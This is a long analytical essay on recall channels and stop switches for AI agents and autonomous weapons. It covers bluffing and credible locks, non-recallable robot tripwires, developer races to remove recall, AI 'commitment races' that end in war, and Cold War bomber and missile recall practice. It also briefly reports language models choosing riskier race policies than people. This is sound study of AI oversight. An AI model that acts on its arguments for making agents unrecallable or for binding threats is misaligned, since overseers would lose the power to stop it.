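Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result holds only if each player makes one choice with certainty. If the first mover sometimes varies its choice at random, a signal of that choice gives the second mover information worth acting on. They proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that it comes close to the full first-mover advantage when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an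 experiment with four versions of a similar game, varied how reliable the second mover's signal was. Once players had some experience, they did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

Small errors of observation are therefore a weak reason to dismiss locks. But all this work covers only accidental errors. The owner of an AI agent can send a false signal on purpose, which is harder for the opponent to deal with.

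### Whether the opponent believes it

Suppose North announces a lock but secretly keeps an override. If South yields, North gets 5, as it would with a real lock. If South presses on, North recalls its vessel and gets 1, whereas with a real lock it would lose 10. As long as South cannot tell the difference, bluffing is never worse for North than a real lock and may be much better. South can work this out too, so it has good reason to doubt the announcement.

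South does not need to be certain that the lock is real, however. If it presses on, it gets 5 against a bluff and −10 against a real lock. If it yields, it gets 1. South therefore does better to yield if it thinks the chance of a real lock is above 4 in 15, or about 27%. A worse collision would lower this threshold, so even weak evidence of a lock may persuade an opponent with much to lose to yield.

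Bluffers cannot rely on this, because if bare announcements worked, every navy would make them and none would bother with a real lock. The true share of real locks would then drop below 27%, and South would be right to press on. Only evidence that a bluffer could not easily fake can keep South's belief that a lock is real above 27%.

Politicians have tried bare announcements anyway. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". According to *The Art of Commitment*, his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no such missiles. He conceded that the performance might intimidate someone, but he did not want the American government to rely on a similar ritual.

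An owner can prove that a software agent has a stop switch by pressing it once, but proving that it has none is much harder. The owner would have to let the opponent inspect the code, the chips and every route for updates, and then show that the inspected program is the one actually running. The inspection would also show the opponent where the agent is vulnerable. Smart contracts come closest to an exception, because anyone can read the code on the blockchain and check whether it includes a pause function. A drone's software has no such public record, and its owner has good reason to keep it secret.

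### Agents with fixed instructions

Schelling describes a human buyer who acts for a company and may not spend more than $16,000. If the company's directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, the buyer gets his price. The directors give up control only for as long as the negotiation lasts, by making themselves unavailable.

This works only if the seller can see the instructions and knows that nobody can change them. In a 1991 article on what he called game-playing agents, the economist Michael Katz found that an agent generally gives his employer no new power to commit if the other side cannot observe the agent's contract. As with the bluff in the strait, a seller who cannot read the instructions will not change his behaviour because of them, so the employer might as well tell the agent to take the best deal on offer.

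A company that sends an AI agent to negotiate is usually in this second position. It can say it told the agent never to go above a certain price, but it can rewrite that instruction in seconds without the other side knowing. Giving up the power to recall the agent does not strengthen the company's bargaining position if the other side can check neither the instruction nor whether the company has really given up that power.

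Schelling also noted that an agent's concern for its reputation can make its threats more credible. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it will have to settle many later accidents. Likewise, a firm that runs negotiating agents for thousands of customers would have reason to refuse a concession that others would hear about. Its threats would be credible even if it openly kept the power to stop any of its agents at any time.

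### Who can still turn aside

Schelling applied the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to bargaining. Just before an accident, one driver may be unable to stop while the other still can, and the law holds the second driver responsible. A bargainer tries to leave that last chance to the opponent. Protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer succeed if the driver can brake faster than they can get up, but fail if the bulldozer has no brakes.

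So a lock is harmful against an opponent who has already locked, or who can no longer steer. Suppose North locks its vessel and also jams South's radio link. If South's vessel is set to continue when it receives no signal, North has removed South's only means of yielding, and the two collide. The lock is unnecessary if South's vessel is instead set to turn for home, because the jamming alone clears the strait. A navy that relies on its lock should therefore want its rival's recall channel to work perfectly, even though jamming that channel may seem to fit the same aggressive strategy.

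Speed can also leave an opponent no time to back down. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that the US Navy's Phalanx gun can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. He compares autonomous weapons on opposing sides with the trading programs blamed for "flash crashes", which sold to one another faster than people could follow. Schelling's opponent has time to see that the bridge is burning and decide to withdraw. Between two fast machines, the decision to yield may come too late, or people may have to write it into the software in advance, without knowing that the other side's machine cannot be recalled.

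### Robots as tripwires

Autonomous weapons also weaken an older kind of commitment, which a country makes by stationing its soldiers where an attack would kill them. Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Red Army, and answered that "they can die". Their deaths would make it almost impossible for an American president to stay out of the war, and Soviet leaders knew it. Leys imagines Congress replacing the troops on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. Voters would not demand revenge for destroyed robots, so South Korea might doubt that the United States would fight.

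A lock that prevents recall could restore the commitment. Leys describes robots already in place that would strike North Korean targets if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. South Korea would have to believe that Washington would not call the robots off, so the robots would cut all communication with their commanders when they decided to strike. Until then, the commanders could repair them, move them or switch them off. The lock would therefore apply only during the few hours in which the United States might be tempted to back down.

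Leys presents this as an option but warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set off the robots and start a war that neither side wanted. Opponents can also exploit the threshold. Schelling observed that they test a commitment with intrusions too small to trigger it, then gradually enlarge them. People on the spot can decide that the tenth small incursion is one too many, but the designers of a machine that cannot be recalled have to fix the threshold beforehand. If they set it high enough that an exercise won't set off the robots, North Korea can do as it likes just below it.

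In *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, Straub (2016) examined the general case, in which states or other groups use non-recallable craft or hostile software as a deterrent. He compared them with nuclear deterrence and with the Japanese soldiers who fought on for years after the Second World War because they did not know, or did not believe, that it had ended. Leys takes up the comparison but adds that the American military was not trying to build such a weapon. Its research programme on drone swarms sought machines that could keep working when they lost contact, and such machines can still obey an order that gets through.

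### When the opponent needs a promise

Every threat includes a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. As Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, "One more step and I shoot" stops a person only if he also believes that he will not be shot if he stands still. A tripwire has this promise built in, because nothing happens unless someone crosses it. This is why giving up the power to recall suits deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something.

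Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw. The threatener usually starts inflicting harm and continues until the opponent complies. The threatener must therefore be able to stop the harm, "or else there is no inducement".

Suppose that a navy's drones are attacking a rival's ships to make it leave an island. The rival would lose 6 from further attacks and 4 from leaving. If leaving ends the attacks, the rival will leave, because losing 4 is better than losing 6. If nobody can call off the drones, the attacks will continue whether or not it leaves. The rival then loses 10 by leaving and 6 by staying, so it stays, and the threat fails even though it is fully credible.

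The rival must believe both that the navy can stop and that it will. Schelling thought it was hard to give such assurances without a long record of keeping one's word or an exchange of hostages. But an owner without recall cannot give them at all. Schelling compared the power to make promises to a company's legal right to be sued. Being sued is unpleasant, but a company without that right could not borrow money, because no lender would trust it to repay. A working recall channel likewise exposes its owner to pressure but lets others rely on the owner's word.

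The power to recall is also needed after a threat has failed. Once the opponent has gone ahead anyway, an irrevocable commitment can no longer deter them, and both sides would usually prefer to undo it. For example, two navies that can see their vessels closing on each other would both want a working way to recall them.

Leys's last scenario shows how using weapons that it cannot recall could hurt a state once it tries to end a war. In the first days of a conflict between the United States and China, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and each side destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which has not received word of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles until they have restored their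 satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

The scenario is invented, but the mechanism requires only a weapon that keeps operating after its owner loses contact with it. The Japanese holdouts did not endanger the peace in this way because, as Leys notes, soldiers stranded on remote islands were nearly harmless. Submersibles that can sink a cruiser are dangerous, and their owner would have to decide before launch whether it is more likely to need a threat it cannot withdraw or the ability to keep a ceasefire.

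## Would rival developers each remove recall even if all would be better off keeping it?

A developer may want to remove recall simply because it fears attacks on the channel. It can then decide by comparing two expected losses. Let m be the chance that the agent needs recalling during some period, r the chance that the recall works, and L the loss it averts. Let a be the chance of a hostile stop in the same period, and X the loss from one. The developer should keep the channel if

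m × r × L > a × X.

Suppose, for illustration, that m is 0.5%, r is 0.9, L is $200 million and X is $5 million. The channel then saves an average of $0.9 million. Hostile stops cost an average of $0.5 million if a is 10%, so the developer keeps the channel, but they cost $1.5 million if a is 30%, so the developer removes it. The savings equal the costs when a is 18%. Better authentication lowers a, which strengthens the case for keeping the channel.

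The answer is sensitive to m. If m were 1%, the threshold would double to 36%. But m is also the hardest of the five quantities to estimate, because a developer can count the hostile stops it has suffered but may never have seen the accident that recall is meant to prevent.

### Harm to other people

If bystanders bear most of the damage from an accident and the developer bears only a quarter of L, the developer gains $0.225 million from the channel instead of $0.9 million. It then removes the channel whenever a is above 4.5%, including at 10%. When a is between 4.5% and 18%, removal is good for the developer but bad for everyone taken together, and the developer does it without any pressure from rivals.

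Hostile stops can also hurt other people, such as customers who rely on the service. If the developer bore a quarter of both X and L, the threshold would return to 18%. The bias towards removal therefore arises only if the developer bears a smaller share of the harm from accidents than from hostile stops. That seems plausible for an agent that can injure strangers, since a stopped agent costs its developer revenue immediately.

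Rivals' decisions affect this calculation if attackers choose among developers. Suppose ten developers bear their losses in full, and an attacker stops one agent per period, picked at random from those that still have a recall channel. Each developer faces a 10% chance of being attacked and keeps its channel. If five of them remove theirs for some other reason, the chance for the remaining five rises to 20%, above the threshold, so they remove theirs too. Each of the ten has lost a channel that was worth $0.4 million to it after the cost of attacks. No developer can profitably restore its own, because it would be the only target.

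All ten developers would be better off keeping recall, and none wanted to be the first to remove it. They face a coordination problem, so a credible agreement to keep the channels would hold without further enforcement. The story also assumes that the attacker keeps trying as targets disappear. The recorded attacks on trains, robotaxis and malware don't show attackers moving from one owner to the next in this way.

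### Two rivals who choose at the same time

The bargaining motive involves a rival from the start. In the strait, the two navies each get 3 if both keep recall and −10 if both lock. If only one locks, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The same payoffs could apply to two developers whose agents are negotiating how to divide the profits of a joint venture, with a ruinous lawsuit in place of the collision.

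Now suppose each side must choose without seeing what the other does. If the rival locks with probability p, keeping recall is worth 3 − 2p on average and locking is worth 5 − 15p. These are equal when p is 2/13, or about 15%. If each side locks with that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. There is then about a 2.4% chance that both lock, and each side expects 2.69, less than the 3 it would get if both kept recall.

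The probability can represent what each side believes about a rival whose character and plans it cannot see, so the result can apply even if neither side chooses at random. The game also has two equilibria in which one side always locks and the other always yields, but because both sides choose at the same time, they need some way of knowing which of them should yield.

The damage from a collision has a large effect on how often the two sides risk one.

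| Payoff to each if both lock | Chance that each locks | Chance that both lock | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 2.96 |
| −10 | 15% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |

A milder collision leaves both sides worse off because each takes the risk so much more often. Harm that falls on bystanders instead of the developers has the same effect. If a collision does 10 units of damage per side but each developer bears only 1, the developers behave as in the last row and collide about ten times as often as they would if they bore all the damage.

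In all three rows, a developer that knew its rival had locked would keep recall and yield. That changes if the payoff from a collision rises above 1, the payoff from yielding. Suppose it is 2, perhaps because backing down would bankrupt the developer. A developer then does better by locking, whether its rival keeps recall (5 rather than 3) or locks (2 rather than 1). Both lock, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept recall. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals are sure to remove recall although both would be better off keeping it. If a collision would be catastrophic, the game is different, and fear of the collision restrains both sides most of the time.

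### Locks that might not hold

Every lock in the strait example works, but a real developer may try to lock its agent and fail. Since the 1980s, economists have studied bargaining in which attempts to commit can fail.

Vincent Crawford (1982) analysed two bargainers who announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each can back down, at a loss whose size only it knows. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), the two may fail to agree, and every equilibrium carries some risk of failure when large losses from backing down are unlikely. Weak commitments can lead to failure because a bargainer who expects the other to back down easily has more reason to try an aggressive demand.

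How hard it is to back down also affects how much each side gets. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) let both sides revoke their demands at a cost and found a single equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with that player's marginal cost of revoking. The model does not predict a breakdown in bargaining. It suggests that developers might compete to make recall expensive long before anyone makes it impossible, for instance by promising customers a large penalty payment for every interruption.

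*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) has the bleakest result. In its model, negotiators can try to bind themselves at a small cost. If attempts never fail, one possible outcome is that one side binds itself and takes everything while the other doesn't try. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, that outcome disappears. Both sides try, and they end in conflict with probability q², which is 81% when q is 90%.

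A simplified version shows why. Suppose two developers split a prize equally if neither is bound, one takes all of it if only that one is bound, and neither gets anything if both are. Each attempt to bind succeeds 90% of the time. If the rival is trying to bind itself, a developer that stays flexible gets half the prize in the 10% of cases where the rival fails, or 5% of the prize on average. A developer that also tries gets the whole prize 9% of the time, when only the rival fails, and half of it 1% of the time, when both fail. That averages 9.5% of the prize, so trying is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.5% of the prize. The rival reasons the same way, so both try, and each gets less than a tenth of the prize on average instead of half.

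If the rival's lock were certain to work, the developer would gain nothing by trying one of its own, so it would save its money and yield. The developer is tempted to try because the rival's lock might fail, and locks on software are uncertain in this way.

The result depends on when negotiators can commit. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashing commitments may be unavoidable in the 2008 model if negotiators can attempt them only before talks begin and cannot be sure of success. In a later model, from *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and negotiators can make new ones, which leads to a war of attrition with late agreement. Two developers whose locks expire might likewise lose months to a standoff but avoid a permanent breakdown.

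People also seem to press a bargaining advantage less hard than theory predicts, though automated negotiators may not show the same restraint. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which the person receiving an offer could commit beforehand to rejecting low ones. Players used these commitments to get more, but less than predicted. They demanded less through them than people demand when they have the same advantage as proposers.

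### Committing before thinking

If moving first wins, both sides will want to move sooner. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) examines where this could lead for advanced AI systems that judge every action only by its expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself unless it has a reputation to protect. If it learns of a rival's commitment before making its own, it will therefore adapt to that commitment. Each agent does better to commit while it still knows little about the other, and so before it has thought the matter through.

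If two agents make commitments without knowing about each other, those commitments may conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war.

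The two formulas can give quite different splits. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first can use at most 50. Nash's formula gives them 50 each, while the other gives the first AI 33 and the second 67. If each AI commits to the formula that favours it, they will demand 117 units in total, even though both can sincerely claim to want only a fair share.

One objection is that humans seldom carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems might not either. *The Commitment Races problem* replies that an AI can bind itself by altering its own code, can make the commitment more credible, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. The point about credibility is the weakest for today's developers, because it fits agents that can inspect or simulate one another's reasoning, and a company generally cannot check what a competitor's software will do. Kokotajlo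 was not sure the problem was big, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

A party can also make a rival's early commitment unprofitable by sometimes refusing to give way. Suppose two parties must divide $10 or get nothing, and one commits itself to demanding $6. If the other accepts with a probability just below five in six, the first earns slightly less on average than the $5 it would get from an even split. In the strait, locking is worth less to North than sharing if South holds its course in just over 2 cases out of 15. But North must know South's policy before deciding whether to lock. The policy only produces collisions against a rival that has already locked or that has a different idea of what is fair.

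*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes that agents are under time pressure to commit. The post argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at what the other has committed to. It can also make a graduated commitment. If two agents each claim 51% of a pie and punish any excess in proportion, they end up with 47% each, which is wasteful but far from war. Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent would gain by adding an exception that lets it yield to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. If agents do that, blind commitment becomes advantageous again and the race resumes.

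The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, instead looks for changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they began with (DiGiovanni 2026, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). For example, two AIs might keep their original demands but agree in advance to settle any clash by less destructive means. This alone could backfire, since in the strait a milder collision makes both sides lock more often. DiGiovanni therefore wants the parties to go on bargaining as if conflict were as destructive as before. The agenda is still a list of research problems, including how to make each party want to accept such a change.

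### How many rivals there are and what they know

Most of these models have two players. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the number vary. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

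This model applies to a recall channel if the channel slows a team down or reduces its sales, so that removing it raises the team's score. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More rivals increase the risk in every row. A team weighs the advantage of cutting safety against the risk of disaster if it wins. With more rivals, it is less likely to win and cause that disaster itself, so it has less reason to be careful. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely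 to win against more rivals. Less enmity always reduces the risk. Halving enmity (e) with five teams that know nothing lowers it from 60% to 20%.

In this model, knowing how strong a rival is can be harmful, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the strait, knowing what a rival has already done helps, because a navy that sees its rival's lock in time will yield. Developers that want to avoid a double lock should therefore disclose their locks, whatever they decide to publish about their capabilities.

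Newer work supports the finding about the number of developers more clearly than the one about their knowledge of each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting up the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It also describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's result probably differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the latter's teams choose only once, whereas firms that set their pace over time need to see whether a rival is still holding back.

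The effect of the number of parties also depends on whether a single holdout can block everyone. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if a deal needs unanimous consent, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments cause waste, and efficient equilibria exist only with few players and commitments that are likely to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. An agent that cannot be recalled would therefore gain little in a market where the others can trade without it, but a lot where it can block the others, as in a narrow strait.

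### Assumptions behind the gloomy results

The simplest model of mutual locking assumes that two rivals choose at the same time, meet once, have no reputation to protect and answer to no regulator. If one side visibly moves first, they no longer collide. Their payoffs then total 6, the same as when they share, so only the slower side loses from the lock.

Repeated encounters can support restraint. Suppose the navies share the strait until one of them locks its vessel. The other then locks its own on every later voyage, and the offender has to yield. The offender gains 2 once and then loses 2 on each later voyage, so locking first brings no net gain if the chance of meeting again after each voyage is at least one half. This requires a lock that lasts for a single voyage, because a navy with a permanently locked vessel could not yield when punished. Repetition does not guarantee restraint,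 however. Kokotajlo points out that the side that commits first can also dominate a repeated game, and a reputation for never backing down may be worth as much as one for cooperating.

Familiarity seems to help bargainers agree. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models familiar bargainers as ones who will not stay with an arrangement that both would rather renegotiate, and finds that they reach agreement immediately.

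A long race can also have the opposite effect on a developer that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over an uncertain number of rounds, and being behind drove unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same kind of game. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps but raised the risk of a setback if the company won. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. Neither game included a recall channel, but both suggest that a trailing developer poses the greater risk.

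How much the winner gains over the loser also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that loses safely still gets part of the winner's payoff, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less reason either country has to accept extra risk.

A regulator could change the game in the strait with a fairly small penalty. If locking carried an expected fine of more than 2, it would be worth less than 3 against a rival that keeps recall. Locking is already the worse choice against a rival that locks, so both sides would then keep recall whatever they expected of each other. The expected fine depends on the chance of detection, so if that chance were one in four, the actual fine would have to exceed 8. A regulator can raise the chance of detection by demanding access to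 the code and testing the stop itself.

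## How did nuclear planners treat the recall of bombers and missiles?

No regulator could fine the United States or the Soviet Union for giving up the ability to recall weapons. Both feared an accidental nuclear strike, and each faced an enemy with strong reasons to attack its recall channel. None of the railways, taxi companies or malware writers whose stop signals came under attack had both problems at once. Cold War nuclear planning is therefore a better guide than those cases to what a careful owner does under serious threat.

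The political scientist Peter Feaver called the planners' problem the "always/never" dilemma. As the military affairs website War on the Rocks summarizes it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. An enemy could be tempted into a surprise attack if the weapons might fail afterward, while a weapon that fires by accident could start an unintended war. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that American commanders had to "do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

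A recall channel lets a government undo a mistaken launch, but it also makes an intended strike less reliable, because the channel could malfunction or an enemy could use it. American planners gave bombers a recall procedure and relied on it heavily, but they refused to give missiles one.

### Bombers that turned back by default

In 1958 the chief of staff of the US Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would catch his bombers on the ground, because radar gave little warning and the country's leaders had no quick way to reach a decision. In the top-secret *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he told the other service chiefs that he had arranged for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, to launch its alert force automatically in an emergency.

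Bomber crews would fly towards their targets only as far as a set point on the route. If they had not received a "go" word by then, they would turn for home. The Air Force called this procedure "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". An AI agent with the same default would stop unless it received an instruction to continue.

According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, bomber crews who received an attack order checked it with their base command, cross-checked the message and radio frequency in case it was a decoy, and waited for further confirmation. Even after the crews had passed the turning point, commanders could recall them until they dropped their bombs.

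The procedure let commanders act on a warning they did not trust. The Air Force chief expected future radars to produce false alarms and noted that missiles launched in response "could not be turned back". Bombers could take off at once to escape an attack on their bases while leaders found out whether the alarm was real.

A rough calculation shows how much recall mattered. Suppose that losing the force on the ground would do a country 10 units of harm and that attacking by mistake would do it 100. Launching a weapon that cannot be recalled is worthwhile only if the warning is at least 91% likely to be genuine. If commanders can recall the weapon, and a wasted flight does 0.1 units of harm, they should launch on any warning more than about 1% likely to be genuine. Even if recall fails once in a thousand flights, the threshold rises only to about 2%. Recall made the bombers a better deterrent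 because commanders could get them off the ground before they were sure an attack was coming, which helped the bombers survive it.

The drawback was that the bombers depended on receiving the "go" order. In tests, it reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, about 5 of every 100 bombers would miss the order and turn back by mistake, fewer than a successful surprise attack would destroy on the ground. But peacetime tests are a poor guide to wartime jamming, and an enemy who blocked the order could have turned back many more. Because crews turned back unless told to proceed, the enemy had little to gain from forging a recall order but had a reason to jam the "go" order.

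The Air Force chief also overstated his case when he wrote that a launch on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". Armed bombers can crash, as a B-52 carrying two large warheads did near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. The accident triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the warheads, according to a history of nuclear locks by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. A mass take-off could also look like an attack. SAC used this during the Suez crisis of 1956, when it put alert crews into the air so that they would show up on Soviet radar, as Time reported. It could send such a signal partly because it could call the crews back.

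Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) popularized the idea that a rule protecting bomber crews from forged recall orders also blocks genuine ones. In the novel, an equipment fault sends an attack order to a group of American bombers. The crews are trained to disregard any spoken recall after receiving an attack order, because an enemy could imitate a familiar voice, so they ignore even the president and bomb Moscow.

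In the novel, a recall order that the crews could authenticate would have saved Moscow. The Air Force insisted that it could call back its real bombers at any time. According to Time, no bomber had reached the turning point in an emergency scramble, so the Air Force had never had to recall one from beyond it. The novel and the film *Dr. Strangelove* may have worried the Air Force enough to make its own film about presidential control, which it never showed to the public, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

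### Missiles that nobody could call back

The same command refused to give its operational missiles a recall or self-destruct mechanism. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if the missile flew off course, but SAC kept them off operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would learn how to detonate the whole force in flight. Its commander, General Thomas Power, said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would have a "fail-disable potential", meaning that people with inside knowledge could use it to turn the weapons into duds. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes both points from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*.

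Power trusted recall for bombers but not for missiles, and he may have had good reasons. A bomber has a crew that can question a suspicious message, and if it turns back by mistake, its commanders can send it out again. A missile has nobody on board to question an order to destroy it, and its destruction can't be undone.

Missile crews improvised a different way to stop a launch. Blair (2015), a former launch officer and later a Princeton scholar, describes what SAC did when its instruments suggested that a Minuteman missile was about to launch by itself. A security team parked a truck on the silo lid and left it in neutral. The lid would slide sideways before lift-off, and the team hoped the truck would then fall in and crush the missile. The Soviets could not have triggered this method with a forged radio order, but it could work only before launch.

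A president warned of an attack had to choose between keeping missiles in silos, where they might be destroyed, and launching missiles he could not recall. Strategic Air Command nevertheless leaned towards launching. A 1968 history of the command suggested that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019). War plans of the Carter and Reagan years included the option of launching on warning.

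Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to destroy missiles after an unauthorized launch. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, observed that the United States and the Soviet Union had each agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any weapon it launched by accident. Neither the United States nor, as far as is publicly known, the Soviet Union had built the means to do so.

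In Frankel's design, satellites and sensors near the silos would detect a launch and alert a control centre. Someone with the authority to order a launch would decide whether this one was a mistake. If it was, the centre would send a code through satellites to the missile, which would destroy its warheads high above the earth. The radio equipment was ordinary, and Frankel calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need no more than about 12 watts.

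The harder part was convincing the country under threat that the weapon had been stopped. An owner has to prove this, just as an owner who locks a weapon has to prove that it is locked. Switching off the warhead by radio would have been cheaper, but the other side would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. A conventional explosion could be faked. Frankel therefore considered letting the warhead explode weakly at the top of its flight, where the target country could detect the X-rays and know that the weapon was gone.

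### The stolen code

Power raised the obvious objection that an enemy who got hold of the code could use it to destroy a missile force that its owner had meant to launch. Frankel's reply has several parts.

He first considered the risk that an enemy would guess the code, a random string of 32 ones and zeros with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts during its flight, the chance of a correct guess would be about 1 in 43 million. Interception was also manageable, because the missile would generate a new code at intervals and send it to the control centre encrypted with a random key that existed only at the two ends.

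Theft of the codes by a spy is a more serious risk. Frankel proposed storing the codes for different groups of missiles in different places, so that one theft would expose only part of the force. He would also split individual codes between centres, so that a thief would need pieces from several of them. A code could be recovered without all its pieces, provided enough were available, so that losing one centre would not disable the system.

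None of this brings the risk to zero, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. So Frankel added a "disable code", which the leadership could send to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently once it had made an irreversible decision to attack. Until then, in peace or in a crisis, the weapon would remain recallable.

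This answers much of Power's objection, but it cannot protect a country that launches on an uncertain warning and wants to be able to destroy its missiles in flight. The destruct link gives that country's leaders about 20 more minutes to learn whether the attack is real, but they must leave the link working during that time, so a stolen code would still work too. Frankel excludes this case from his advice to send the disable code after a legitimate launch.

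The risk of stolen codes also differs from the risk of ordinary breakdown, even when the average loss is the same. If each of 1,000 missiles has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10 will fail. If there is a 1% chance that an enemy has every code, the average loss is again 10 missiles, but the actual loss is either none or all 1,000. An enemy planning a first strike cares about the chance of disabling all of them, so dividing the codes matters more than making each one longer.

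Recall might also make leaders too ready to launch. In the earlier calculation, launching a missile without recall was worthwhile only if the warning was at least 91% likely to be genuine. With a destruct link that works 99 times out of 100, the threshold drops to about 9%. After ten launches on false alarms, however, there would be a nearly 10% chance that the link had failed to destroy at least one missile, and the other side might have retaliated in the meantime. Frankel conceded that a president could use the link to "play chicken" but thought the record of the previous 40 years made this unrealistic, although the presidents in that period had no such link.

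Frankel searched military archives and asked former officials but found no sign that the US government had ever studied the question. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, revived the proposal in 2024. They argue that officials have greatly underestimated how well modern cryptography can secure a one-way radio link to a missile. Their argument assumes that an enemy has not gained access another way, by tampering with the missile's electronics. They say that no American missile can yet be recalled or disarmed in flight.

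### Locks on the order to arm

American planners did adopt authentication at an earlier stage, through the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. Higher authorities hold the code and send it with the order to use the weapon, so having the weapon is not enough to use it. Later designs disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock, and only the factory can then repair it.

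The locks on nuclear weapons arose from worry that allies might use American bombs without permission. Around 1960, inspectors visited air bases in Germany and Turkey, where the bombs were loaded on allied aircraft, ready for use, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. American control depended on an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

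The US military resisted the locks for a long time. By Bellovin's account, it eventually accepted them because they gave commanders more freedom. In times of tension, commanders could scatter their weapons to protect them from attack or capture and still control their use. Fail Safe offered much the same trade-off for bombers, which suggests that commanders accept a restraint more easily if it lets them do something that would otherwise be too dangerous.

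Even so, the locks spread slowly. Some weapons had them by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many American battlefield weapons still lacked them. Installation took two more years, and in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

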